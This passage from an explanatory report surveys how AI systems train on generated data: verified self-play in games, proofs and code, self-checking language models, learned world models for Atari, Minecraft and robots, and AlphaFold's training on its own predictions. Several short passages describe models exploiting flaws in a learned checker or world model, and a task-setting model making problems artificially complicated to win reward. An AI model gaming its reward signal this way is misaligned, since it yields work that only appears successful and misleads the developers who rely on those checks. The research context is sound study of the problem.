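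The disagreement is also partly about what "collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use it to mean error that grows without limit, which accumulation can prevent. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a model has collapsed if it does significantly worse than one trained on the same amount of real data. A model can meet that definition even if its error stays limited. The model in the smaller experiment by Yang and colleagues arguably does, because the generated documents raised accuracy by 2.3 percentage points, while real text would have raised it by 5.5. But for someone who cannot get more real text, the useful comparison is with repeating the text they already have, and the generated documents did better than that.

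## Generated data that can be checked: games, proofs and programs

A model that trains on unchecked pictures or documents also learns the errors in them. A checker can remove many of those errors, and its verdicts can give the model information it lacked.

### The propose-and-check loop

A model attempts each problem many times, a checker marks every attempt right or wrong, and the developers train the model on the right ones. The improved model then makes the next batch of attempts, and the cycle repeats.

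Suppose 2% of a model's attempts at some hard problems are right, and the checker never makes a mistake. Out of 10,000 attempts, the checker keeps about 200 correct solutions. The model generated all of them but could not distinguish them from the other 9,800. Each verdict provides about 0.14 bits of information on average, or about 1,400 bits for the whole batch. This information is the external signal that Li and colleagues added to the data processing inequality.

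In mathematics, the axioms already determine whether a proof is valid, but a model with limited computing power can still learn from the results of checking proofs, as AlphaZero learned from the rules of chess.

Even a small flaw in the checker can leave many wrong answers in the data. Suppose 200 of 10,000 attempts are right. A checker that accepts every right answer and 2% of the wrong ones would keep 200 right answers and 196 wrong ones. On harder problems, where only 0.1% of attempts are right, the same checker would keep 10 right answers and about 200 wrong ones.

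Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, distinguish between two kinds of checker error, accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones. Rejecting right answers usually does less harm. If a checker rejects a random fifth of 200 right answers, 160 remain, and the model can replace the other 40 by making more attempts.

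The effect of accepting wrong answers depends on whether the checker's mistakes are random. Suppose half of the kept answers are right, and the next model reproduces them in the same proportions. If the checker errs at random, it accepts only 2% of the wrong answers in the next round, and 98% of what it keeps is right. But if it always accepts the same wrong answers, they all pass again, and half of the kept answers will be wrong however many rounds follow.

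### Exact checkers: Go and formal proofs

AlphaZero learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Before each move, it searches through possible continuations, guided by a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning. The network then learns from the moves the search favored and from the result of the game. A better network makes the search stronger, which produces better games to learn from.

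The rules determine every legal move and every result, so AlphaZero could produce as many exact samples as its computing budget allowed.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that applies the same approach to mathematics. AlphaProof writes proofs in the formal language of Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step is logically valid. The starting model had 3 billion parameters and had been trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 proof steps written by people.

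Every game of Go starts from the same position, but a system that learns to prove theorems needs a large supply of theorems to try. The AlphaProof team used a language model to translate about 1 million mathematics problems written in ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements. A mistranslated problem was still useful, because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove the resulting statement.

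AlphaProof got better at solving unseen problems throughout its main training, which took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips). Afterwards, it proved 33.2% of a set of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems with two TPU-minutes per problem, and 43.7% with 12 TPU-hours per problem.

For the hardest problems, the system also generated variants of each problem and trained on them. This raised the share solved to 53.9% with 50 TPU-days per problem and 58.3% with 500, so the tenfold increase in computing added only 4.4 percentage points. On problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, the same increase added 10.6 points.

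At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, and a separate program solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof solved neither of the two combinatorics problems, and its success rate on past ones was 20.3%, compared with 75.7% in number theory. An exact checker was therefore not enough to make the system equally good in every area of mathematics. A model that almost never proposes a correct proof generates almost no verified proofs to train on.

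### Tasks that the model sets itself

AlphaProof still depended on a million problems from people. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write its own problems. Each problem consists of a short program, an input and the resulting output, with one of the three hidden. The model has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples.

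The checker is the programming language Python, which runs the code. It also supplies the correct answer when the model has to predict an output, so it works as an exact simulator. Zhao and colleagues allowed only programs that always give the same result for the same input, which they tested by running each one twice.

The model receives a reward for setting tasks as well as for solving them. Setting a task that it solves in a quarter of its attempts earns 0.75, and setting one that it solves in half of them earns 0.5. Tasks that it always or never solves earn nothing for being set. This encourages the model to set tasks that are difficult but solvable.

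The main starting model was a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 specialised for code. Its average score on coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2% to 50.4%. The best comparable model, trained on 57,000 problems collected by people, reached 48.6%. Most of the gain was in mathematics, although the added training used only programs, so training in a field where answers are easy to check can improve results in a related one.

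The gain was 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 13.2 for one with 14 billion. On tests similar to the training tasks, the smallest model seemed to level off, while the two larger ones were still improving after 200 training steps.

"Zero data" refers only to this last stage, since the starting models had already learned from large amounts of text and code. The ordinary 7-billion-parameter model gained 7 points, while the one specialised in code gained 10.2. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025), a study of the same method in two model sizes, concludes that the starting model's reasoning ability still limits what self-play can achieve. This resembles gwern's explanation that the small model improved at French because it had already half learned the language.

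Another weakness of self-set tasks is that Python and Lean can check an answer but not whether the question was worth asking. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, argue that this is why models stop improving over long runs of such training. The model that writes the problems learns to make them artificially complicated, which earns a reward without helping the model that solves them.

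The remedy was to have the language model also score each new problem for clarity and for relevance to a set of unsolved target problems. After 200 rounds with Lean as the checker, a 7-billion-parameter model solved more problems than a 671-billion-parameter model given four attempts at each. The method still needed the target problems to direct the training.

### When the model is its own checker

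Many subjects have no equivalent of Lean, so researchers have also tried having a model check its own answers. This can work if the model recognises a right answer more reliably than it produces one.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the difference the *generation-verification gap*. They calculate it as a model's accuracy on the answers it keeps after checking them itself, minus its accuracy on all its answers. For example, the largest Qwen2 model solved 8.8% of small Sudoku puzzles, but 25.8% of the answers it kept were right, a gap of 17 points.

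The three smaller Qwen2 models had essentially no gap on the same puzzles, even though checking a Sudoku only requires looking for repeated numbers. On factual questions, even the largest model, which answered 41% correctly, had a gap of less than one point. Recognising a correct fact takes much the same knowledge as stating it.

When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on answers the models had approved, the gap on school mathematics problems almost disappeared within two or three rounds, whatever the model's size. The models also became less likely to produce even one right answer in many attempts. Song and colleagues suspect that the models could not recognise correct but unusual answers, so training gradually removed them.

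These models date from 2024 or earlier. With some checking methods, models trained with more computing power closed a larger share of the gap to a perfect score, so newer models may be able to improve more. Song and colleagues nevertheless consider indefinite improvement unrealistic without new information.

In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had a model write its own questions and check its own answers. One copy of the model wrote mathematics questions, and another answered each one ten times. They treated the most common answer as correct and added the question to the training set only if three to seven of the ten answers matched it.

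A majority vote among a model's answers to the same question can be more accurate than a single answer. If the model is right 40% of the time and its wrong answers are all different, the right answer will usually win. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that voting improved accuracy on three test sets. But if the most common answer is wrong, training on the vote makes the model wrong more often. The vote also adds no outside information, so any benefit comes from better use of what the model has already learned.

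According to the *R-Zero* project page, the average mathematics score of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters rose from 42.6% to 48.1% in the first round, then to 48.4% and 49.1%. About five-sixths of the gain came from the first round. When Huang and colleagues ran further rounds, models of every size they tested eventually got worse. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one round, and the 4-billion-parameter model peaked after three.

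The vote became less reliable as the questions became harder. VentureBeat reports that 79% of the official answers were correct in the first round and that this share then fell.

Repetition also contributed to the plateau. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that the questions stopped becoming more varied at about the time the solver stopped improving. A change that kept the questions varied raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score by an average of 4.4 points. According to *R-Diverse* (2026), questions that look different can also exercise the same reasoning skill, and comparing their wording would miss this repetition. More variety can delay the plateau, but it does not correct a wrong majority vote.

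### How little correct data is enough

Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025) asked in *Escaping Collapse* how much outside help a model needs if it has an exact checker. In their theory, the model attempts every problem several times each round, and the checker keeps the correct answers. The problems the model still cannot solve go to an outside source, such as a person, whose answers may be mostly wrong.

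Amin and colleagues call these answers *weak data*, and β is the minimum share of them that is correct. If β is 0.1, at least one in ten is correct, but the source does not have to mark which ones. The next model trains on both the checked answers and the weak data.

They prove that this procedure eventually produces a model that answers almost every problem correctly, as long as β stays above zero. Each round, the outside source solves at least a share β of the remaining problems. Once a problem has one right answer in the training data, the next model will sometimes repeat it, and the checker can then find it and keep it. With a suitable weight on the weak data, reaching an error rate of ε takes at most about

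(ln(2/ε) + 2)/β + 1

rounds. For an error rate of 5% and a β of 0.1, that is 58 rounds. If only one outside answer in 100 is correct, it is 570.

The idea comes from *boosting*, a technique that combines many weak prediction rules into an accurate one by focusing each new rule on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. Boosting starts with good data and a weak learner, whereas Amin and colleagues start with weak data and a learner strong enough to reproduce it exactly.

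The theory covers only the problems in the training set. It also assumes that the outside source keeps solving a share β of the remaining problems, even though these get harder as the easy ones disappear. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that people answering from scratch would probably not manage this, but think people could by correcting the model's nearly right answers.

They tested the method on a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, with 7,000 school mathematics problems and 374 Python exercises. The table gives the model's accuracy on new problems.

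| Further training | School mathematics | Python |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9% | 27.4% |
| Solutions written by people | 36.9% | 25.8% |
| Five rounds on its own answers, unchecked | 15.3% | 19.4% |
| Five rounds on its own correct answers | 37.1% | 32.0% |
| Five rounds on its own correct answers plus weak data | 44.6% | 32.8% |

The model got worse when trained on unchecked answers, but training on checked ones made it about as good at mathematics as training on human-written solutions. The weak data clearly helped in mathematics but made little difference in Python, perhaps because there were so few exercises.

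The weak data came from the original Gemma model rather than from people. To imitate an outside source, Amin and colleagues gave the model more attempts at the hardest problems and used the checker to select its correct answers. The new information therefore came from the checker's verdicts, which were easy to obtain because people had already supplied the answers to the mathematics problems and the tests for the programs.

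### When each verdict costs a trial

Amin and colleagues assume that checking is efficient and exact, and leave other cases to future work. In the mathematics experiment, five rounds of eight attempts at each of 7,000 problems required 280,000 checks. A computer can compare that many answers with an answer key very quickly. If each check were a 50-second grasp by a robot arm, one arm would need 162 days. If each check required a molecular calculation of 47 core-hours, a single processor core would need about 1,500 years.

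Suppose the gripper company can check 1,000 of the grips its generator proposes for a difficult object. If 2% of them work, it will find about 20 good ones. The failures are informative too, but the company still gets only 1,000 observations, the same number it started with, because it is now limited by how many grips it can check.

The company could train a second model on its 1,000 trials to predict whether a proposed grip will hold, and use it as the checker. Each check would cost almost nothing, but the checker would have learned from the same trials as the generator, so it would have no evidence about wet glasses either. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a 2026 survey, notes the same limit for language models that judge answers, where the reward can be no better than the judge's competence.

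A generator trained with a learned checker also tends to exploit the checker's mistakes. It receives a reward for any grip the checker accepts, whether or not the grip would hold. If the checker always overrates a certain angle, the generator will learn to propose that angle. This is the consistent error in the earlier example, but now the share of wrong answers can grow from round to round. Zhao and colleagues give this risk as a reason for using Python instead of a learned checker.

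Song and colleagues saw signs of the same problem when a model compared its own answers in a knockout tournament. Each round generally improved accuracy less than the last, because the wrong answers that survived were increasingly ones the model had misjudged.

Developers who know the checker's error rates can correct for them during training, and Cai and colleagues report that this improved results. But measuring those rates requires reliable verdicts, and the company's held-back trials probably include no wet glass. The rates may also change once the generator starts to produce more of the grips that the checker misjudges.

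A learned checker can still save trials if the robot tests the grips it accepts. Suppose the checker accepts every good grip and 2% of the bad ones. About half of the accepted grips would then hold, so 1,000 real trials would find about 500 good grips instead of 20. A model trained on so few trials might not be that accurate, but the real trials would at least catch the bad grips it accepted.

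## Learned world models for game agents, robots and vehicles

A system can practise inside a world model instead of in the real environment. In the most direct form of the gripper engineer's plan, the company would train a world model on its 1,000 trials, then use the control software to test the other 99,000 grips inside that model. Researchers have tried versions of this plan since at least 1990.

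### The Dyna loop

The basic method is Dyna, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton published in 1990. The system has a *policy*, which is the rule it uses to choose actions, and a world model. It repeats five steps:

1. The policy takes an action in the real environment, and the system records the situation, the action, the reward and the situation that followed.
2. The system uses this record to improve the world model.
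3. It uses the same record to improve the policy.
4. It picks a situation it has met before and an action, and the model predicts the reward and the next situation.
5. It improves the policy with this prediction, as if it were a real record.

Dyna repeats steps 4 and 5 many times before each real action, so it generates many imagined samples for every real one. Unlike the engineer's plan, it also keeps returning to the real environment. If practice leads the policy into situations that the model predicts badly, the next real records will show the mistake.

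### Why long imagined sequences go wrong

A grip takes many small movements, so the model has to predict each step from its own earlier predictions. If it has a 1% chance of a serious mistake at each step, it has an 86% chance of getting through 15 steps without one, but only 13% for 200 steps and less than 1% for 500. The real figures may be worse, because after one mistake the model is predicting from a situation that may be unlike anything in its training data.

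Practising in a world model can also teach a policy to exploit the model's mistakes, just as a generator learns to exploit a learned checker. *WoVR* (2026) shows a case in which a world model predicted a successful grasp but the real robot failed.

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, proved a limit on how misleading such practice can be:

real reward ≥ imagined reward − C, where

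C = 2γr(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ)² + 4rε_π/(1 − γ).

Both rewards are expected totals over time, with each step counting γ times as much as the one before, and r is the largest possible reward for one step. The model's error, ε_m, is the largest difference between the model's probability for any outcome of a step and the true probability, averaged over the situations in the data. The last term, ε_π, measures in the same way how much the policy has changed since it collected the data. If practice raises the imagined reward by more than C, the real reward must rise too.

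With γ = 0.99 and r = 1, the highest possible total is 100. If the policy has not changed and the model's error is 1%, C is 198, which exceeds that total, so the guarantee is useless. With an error of 0.1%, C is about 20. If γ is 0.9, so that the policy gives less weight to later rewards, the highest possible total is 10 and a 1% error gives a C of 1.8. Looking ten times further ahead therefore multiplies the possible reward by ten but C by about a hundred.

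Janner and colleagues proposed keeping the imagined sequences short. The system picks a real situation from its records, simulates the next k steps, and then starts again from another real situation. Many short sequences can provide as much practice as a few long ones, with less time for errors to build up.

The team's first bound for this method was best at k = 0, which means not using the model at all. It assumed that the model would get worse as fast as the policy changed. When the team measured this, models trained on more data stayed more accurate under new policies. A second bound uses the model's error under the new policy, and it implies that the first imagined step is worthwhile if this error is smaller than ε_π. A good enough model helps because it can predict the results of the current policy's choices, while the recorded data comes from older policies.

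A simulated four-legged robot called Ant did as well after 300,000 real steps (steps in the simulator, not the learned model) as it did after 3 million with a leading method that used no model. For a simulated one-legged robot, the best results came from model-generated sequences that grew from one step to 15 during training, though single steps gave much of the benefit. Sequences of 200 steps worked less well, even though the model was still fairly accurate, and sequences of 500 were too inaccurate for effective learning.

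### Replaying the real samples instead

A tenfold saving may not be strong evidence for the engineer's plan, because a system can also store its real samples and train on them many times, a technique called *experience replay*. Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019) pointed out in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* that a perfect model, used only for situations and actions already on record, would produce the same training data as replay. An imperfect model used in this way should do no better.

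Van Hasselt and colleagues used 26 Atari video games to compare replaying real experience with training on a learned model's output. SimPLe, which trained its policy only on the model's output, used about 102,000 real actions per game, or two hours of play, and 15.2 million simulated ones. For the replay method, the researchers adjusted an existing system, Rainbow, to train more often on each sample. Rainbow matched SimPLe after 70,000 real actions, and after 100,000 its median score was about 25% higher. It had replayed 3.2 million samples and did better in 17 of the 26 games.

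Rainbow seemed much less efficient in the original comparison because its settings were meant for 50 million actions. So a fair test of a world model has to give the competing method as much extra training on the same real samples.

Janner and colleagues trained the method without a world model more often on each real sample, but it improved only slightly. *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning* (2021) made the extra training work by using a set of separate estimates of how good each action is. It reports results at least as good as those of Janner and colleagues, with no world model. Most of the large saving in real samples evidently came from more training on each sample, which did not require generated data.

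Unlike replay, however, a model can predict the result of an action that nobody has tried in a given situation, although the prediction may be wrong. Van Hasselt and colleagues therefore suggest using the model to look ahead from the current situation and choose the next action. If the model predicts a shortcut that does not exist, the system will try it, find out and correct the model. If the system instead practises on the imagined shortcut, it may learn the mistake.

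### Two hours of Atari and an hour of walking

EfficientZero, described in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), uses its learned model to look ahead in this way. After two hours of play per game, its mean score on the 26 games was 190% of the human score, and its median was 116%. DQN, an older system without a world model, had a mean of 220% and a median of 96%, but used 500 times as much data.

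EfficientZero's scores varied widely between games. It beat the human player in only 14 of the 26, and its mean of 190% is partly due to very high scores in a few games.

Methods without a world model also improved. According to *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025), a successor, EfficientZero V2, held the record in mid-2025, but BBF, which has no world model, was a notable rival. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) has since built on BBF and raised its scores in games such as Alien. The best average in Alien was 1,204 points, compared with 7,128 for a person, so two hours of play is still far too little to match a person in some games.

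A strong player can have a weak world model, as the title of *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) suggests. The paper tests a finished model by freezing it, training a new policy inside it and then trying that policy in the real game. The original player may have done well despite a weak model because it kept returning to the real game, which corrected mistakes that the frozen model still contains.

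The same paper shows how much computing it can take to save samples. On one graphics processor, reproducing a player called DreamerV3 took about four hours per game, and one called DIAMOND took about six days. Both learned from two hours of play.

Research on physical robots followed a similar course. In *DayDreamer* (2022), a four-legged robot with a world model learned to roll off its back, stand up and walk in one hour, without a simulator. Two months later, *A Walk in the Park* (2022) reported that a four-legged robot without a world model had learned to walk in about 20 minutes, using fewer than 20,000 samples. The comparison is loose because the first robot also had to learn to get up. But the results suggest that an efficient learning method can make it practical for a real robot to learn to walk, with or without a world model.

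### Minecraft from recordings alone

In all these cases, the system collected its own samples. But the gripper company may have only recordings of past trials and no safe way to run more with a half-trained policy.

DreamerV3 learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft by playing it. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that every copy found one within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play at the game's usual 20 steps a second. Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned from 2,541 hours of recordings by hired players and did not play the game during training.

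*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes the three stages of training Dreamer 4. The world model first learned to predict each video frame from the earlier frames and the player's mouse and keyboard actions. The network then learned to imitate the players and to predict rewards for 20 tasks, such as obtaining a particular tool. Finally, the policy practised inside the world model.

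Each imagined sequence started from a moment in the recordings, as Janner and colleagues had recommended. A separate part of the network estimated the reward that would come after the sequence ended, so the model did not have to generate an entire game. The team also penalised the policy for departing too far from the players' behaviour.

To check the model, a person tried to complete 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The person completed 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier model tested. The model's memory covered only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed without reason.

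The final policy then played 1,000 one-hour games in the real Minecraft. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of them and found a diamond in 0.7%. Experienced human players take 20 minutes on average to find a diamond. A policy built on Gemma 3, a model trained on far more text and images, made the pickaxe in 11% of games and did not get further.

Hafner and colleagues tested the policy before and after practice, using the same recordings for both versions. Practice made the policy faster and more successful, especially at the harder tasks. This is good evidence that a world model can extract more from recordings than imitation does. But they did not compare practice in the world model with a method that learned from the same rewards by replay, so the objection raised about Atari still applies. Their dataset of 2,541 hours is also large by the standards of physical robots.

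In another experiment, more relevant to data scarcity, the team kept all the video but gave the model the players' actions for only 100 hours of it. The model kept 85% of the benefit of having all the actions on one measure of how well it predicted their effects, and 100% on another. With 10 hours of actions, the figures were 53% and 75%. The model had learned most of what it needed from video without recorded actions, which is usually much easier to get.

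### Generated videos of robots

Jang, Ye and colleagues (2025), from the chip company NVIDIA and several universities, apply this idea to robots in *DreamGen*. They start with WAN2.1, a video generator trained on internet video, and train it further on recordings of one robot. Given a photograph of a scene and an instruction, the generator produces a video of the robot doing the task. A second model, trained on real recordings, then infers which movements would have produced the video. They train the robot's policy on the videos and these movements.

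The table gives the results on three real robots. The scores include partial credit, such as for picking up a hammer without hitting the nail.

| Robot | Real demonstrations per task | Generated videos per task | Score with those real demonstrations | Score with generated videos added | Score with the full set of real demonstrations instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR1 humanoid, four tasks | 10, or 25 for folding | 300 | 37% | 46% | 69% (100 per task) |
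| Franka arm, three tasks | About 10 | 100 | 23% | 37% | 57% (100 per task) |
| SO-100 arm, two tasks | 10 and 13 | 40 and 50 | 21% | 45.5% | 38% (40 and 50) |

On the first two robots, the generated videos gave 28% and 40% as much improvement as the full set of real demonstrations. On the third, they did better than the full set, but only because of one task, tic-tac-toe. The humanoid had ten trials per task, so chance could explain much of a nine-point difference. With a different type of policy, its score at hammering fell from 35% to 15% after the team added generated videos. The average improvement on all three robots is more convincing than any single result.

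The system also had more robot data than the ten demonstrations per task. Its video generator had already learned from 2,884 recordings of the humanoid picking things up and putting them down, or 49,895 recordings of Franka arms.

A larger test used 24 simulated kitchen tasks and 240,000 generated videos, or 10,000 per task.

| Real demonstrations per task | Success without generated videos | Success with them |
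|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.6% |
| 30 | 17.4% | 23.3% |
| 100 | 32.1% | 39.9% |
| 300 | 49.6% | 57.6% |

By interpolation between these results, 30 real demonstrations plus the generated videos worked as well as about 49 real demonstrations alone, and 100 worked as well as about 164. That is an amplification factor of about 1.6 in both cases, even with the help of internet video. Success was still rising with the number of videos, but each doubling added only about the same amount. Generating the 240,000 videos took 54 hours on 1,500 graphics processors, or about 20 minutes of processor time per video.

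The most impressive result was on tasks for which the robot had no demonstrations. The team used a generator whose only footage of the humanoid showed it picking things up and putting them down, and produced videos of 14 other actions, such as pouring water, ironing a shirt and opening a laptop. A policy trained on 50 generated videos per task scored 43.2%, compared with 11.2% for one trained on the pick-and-place recordings. In unfamiliar places, the average rose from zero to 28.5%.

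The recordings did not show the robot ironing, so the generator must have learned what ironing looks like from internet videos of people. It still needed the recordings to learn how this robot moves. Before the extra training on them, WAN2.1 almost never produced a video of the robot following the instruction.

### When robots check the generated data

Later systems suggest that checking helps with generated robot data too. *Grounded-Dreamer* (2026) replays the movements in its generated data to verify them. One policy succeeded in an average of 43% of trials on seven tasks when all the data had passed this check, 33% when 80% had passed, and 21% when 50% had. In the two tasks where the team varied the amount of generated data, examples beyond the first 150 or so added little.

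*DexTouch-WM* (2026) tested how well generated samples could replace real ones, using a world model that predicts touch as well as sight. A policy trained on 200 real demonstrations scored an average of 0.731, compared with 0.694 when trained on 100 real and 100 generated ones, though the result varied with the policy and the task. The generated demonstrations still required a person's work. Each took its starting observations and movements from a real demonstration that was not in the world model's training data, and the model predicted only the resulting images and touch readings.

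Other teams also let the policy practise inside the world model, as in Dreamer 4. *World-Gymnast* (2026) reports success rates up to 18 times those from ordinary training on demonstrations, and up to twice those from practice in a conventional simulator. These are the best cases. Because a success rate can't exceed 100%, the 18-fold gain is possible only where the policy trained on demonstrations succeeded less than 6% of the time.

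As practice changes the policy, the policy soon reaches situations that the model has not learned. A fixed model fails most often in these situations, according to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) therefore records the improved policy's attempts and trains the model on them. *VLAW* (2026) also improves the policy and the model in turn, using new attempts by the robot, though so far in only five types of task. Both methods follow Sutton's loop and still need new real samples in every round.

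### Waymo's world model

Waymo (2026) announced a world model in February that can simulate its driverless cars meeting a tornado, an elephant or a truck facing the wrong way. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reported that the company uses these simulations to train its driving software on unusual situations.

Waymo writes that most such models in the industry learn only from a company's own driving data. Such a model would have the gripper company's problem with wet glasses. Waymo instead started from Genie 3, a world model Google DeepMind had trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. It then trained the model further to produce what Waymo's cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) would record. This lets the company explore situations that none of its cars has encountered.

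Engineers can change the simulated weather with a written instruction, move other vehicles, or replay a real drive with the car behaving differently, for instance to test whether it could safely have driven on instead of giving way. That depends on how the other driver would have reacted, which the recording does not show.

The announcement gives no figures for how closely the simulated scenes match real ones, or for how much they improve the driving. Waymo could check ordinary scenes by starting the model from a recorded drive and comparing its prediction with what happened next, but it has no such recording for a tornado. It can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into simulated sensor data, and says that this gives the most realistic results because real footage determines the scene. When a scene isn't based on real footage, a realistic image of an elephant is not evidence that the model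 can correctly predict how an elephant would react to a car.

### Reuse or outside knowledge?

World models can help by getting more out of scarce samples or by adding knowledge from other data. To separate the two effects, researchers have to vary one while keeping the other fixed.

Several teams have kept the robot's labelled data the same and changed only the model's earlier training. In *Surgical WAM* (2026), training on video beforehand raised a surgical robot's best success rate from 79% to 86%. In *X-World* (2026), first adapting the model to video raised success on simulated tasks from 92.1% to 97.4%.

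The benefit of pretraining can differ greatly between tasks. *Motus* (2025) compared a pretrained model with one trained from scratch on real robots, with ten trials each. Pretraining raised the score from 8% to 96% for getting water from a dispenser, but only from 40% to 42% for putting bread in an oven.

It is less clear which other data help most. In *OpenWAM* (2026), starting from robot video instead of a general video generator raised the success rate by about 29 percentage points with one design, to 97.8%, and by about 34 points with another, to 96.6%. In *Learning from Failure* (2026), robots pretrained on human video succeeded 85.3% of the time, compared with 61.3% for robots pretrained on a dataset of robot demonstrations of equal size. *LAWM-3D* (2026) also found human video more useful than robot data for training a world model, but a mixture of both worked best. Robot video shows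 the right kind of body, while human video covers a wider range of actions, so the better choice may depend on which of these the system lacks.

How a model learns from video also matters. *Learning Transferable World-Action Models from Task-Paired Human Videos* (2026) kept the robot data fixed and paired different videos of the same task. When the robot had to follow an example shown at double speed, ordinary video pretraining gave no benefit (30.3% success, versus 30.7% without it), but training on the pairs kept most of its advantage.

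The following table puts these results next to the tests of reuse.

| Study | What stayed the same | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Hasselt and colleagues | About 100,000 real actions per game | Imagined samples or replay | Replay about 25% better |
| *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning* | Real samples from simulated robots | World model or more training on real samples | As good or better without the model |
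| Hafner and colleagues | 2,541 hours of recordings | Imitation alone or with imagined practice | Better with practice, especially on hard tasks |
| *Surgical WAM* | Labelled robot data | Video pretraining | 79% to 86% |
| *X-World* | Final training on the task | Adaptation to video | 92.1% to 97.4% |
| *Motus* | The real-robot task | Pretraining | 8% to 96% on one task, 40% to 42% on another |
| *Learning from Failure* | Robot data for the task and size of the pretraining dataset | Robot or human data for pretraining | 61.3% to 85.3% |

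Reusing samples can therefore greatly reduce how many are needed, by up to tenfold on simulated robots, but the fairest comparisons found that replay could save as many samples as a world model. Replay may not match Dreamer 4, however. Outside data explain the results that replay could not produce, such as a robot pouring water when none of its own recordings showed pouring.

Even then, the generated samples may not be necessary. In DreamGen, the generator learns from outside video and the policy learns from the generator's videos, but a policy could also learn from outside video directly. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare DreamGen with methods that do this. The survey *Video Generation Models as World Models* (2026) describes a related test, Fast-WAM, in which most of the gain came from learning to predict video during training, and little from predicting the future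 while the robot was acting. *Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) similarly found that a model with general video training predicted robot video much better than one trained on robot video alone, though it cautions that better predictions do not guarantee better control.

The supply of outside video is also growing. *DreamDojo* (Gao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained a world model on 44,000 hours of human video before giving it any robot data, according to the same survey. The gripper company could start from such a model, but it would still have to measure force on its own robot, because ordinary video does not record how hard a hand is squeezing and shows skin rather than rubber against glass.

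## Laboratory science: proteins, materials and the choice of experiments

Robots could iron a shirt without ironing demonstrations because their video generator had learned from a more plentiful kind of data. Biologists also have one kind of data that is more plentiful than another for proteins, which are chains of amino acids that fold into three-dimensional structures. Determining one structure in the laboratory can take months or years, but gene sequencing has made it easy to collect amino acid sequences. By 2021, biologists had determined the structures of around 100,000 different proteins and knew billions of sequences.

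### AlphaFold 2 and its own predictions

AlphaFold 2, from the company DeepMind, predicts a protein's structure from its sequence. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports its results in a blind test on proteins with unpublished structures. Its median error for a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best system.

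Part of its training resembled the gripper engineer's plan:

1. The team trained a first network on experimental structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive.
2. This network predicted structures for 355,993 other sequences.
3. The team kept only the predictions in which the network had high confidence.
4. It trained a new network of the same design from scratch, taking 75% of the examples from the predictions and 25% from the archive.

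Jumper and colleagues write that this "considerably improves" accuracy, although they plot the effect in a chart and give no number in the text. They also say the design reaches high accuracy when trained on experimental structures alone, so the predictions refined a system that already worked.

The second network did more than copy the first, because it had to reach the same answers from less evidence. To predict a structure, AlphaFold 2 compares the protein with related sequences, often from other species. If two amino acids touch, a mutation in one tends to go with a mutation in the other, so positions that change together are probably close in space. The first network received all the related sequences it could use, while the second received only some of them and only part of each protein.

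The sequences therefore supplied information that the experimental structures lacked. To measure how much AlphaFold 2 depends on them, the team repeated its blind-test predictions without two large sequence collections, which include material from environmental microbes. Removing either one lowered the average score by less than 1 point out of 100, but removing both lowered it by 6.1 points. Scores for most proteins hardly changed, while a few fell by more than 20 points. Accuracy generally fell substantially when a protein had fewer than about 30 related sequences.

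The confidence filter relied on the model's assessment of its own answers, which Song and colleagues found to be useless for some tasks. Self-assessment works better for protein structures. On 10,795 structures outside the training data, AlphaFold 2's main confidence score had a correlation of 0.76 with the true accuracy of its predictions. *SSL for Co-Folding Part 2*, a blog post about predicted structures as training data, reports that the filter used a different score, based on predicted distances, and that the team chose only proteins with at least 200 related sequences. The team therefore generated training data mainly for proteins where the first network was likely to be right.

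Another team later reproduced the training with 270,000 predicted structures. *OpenProteinSet* reports that the team's version scored 73.8 on 90 test cases, compared with 74.6 for the original, a difference well within the statistical error. But the team lacked the resources to train a first network, so it used the finished AlphaFold 2 to make the predictions. The result confirms that the method works when a strong model supplies the predictions, but it does not test whether a system can reach the same accuracy by training on predictions from its own first network.

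### Predictions that pass on an assumption

More recent systems use far more predicted structures. The following table relies mainly on the figures in *SSL for Co-Folding Part 2*.

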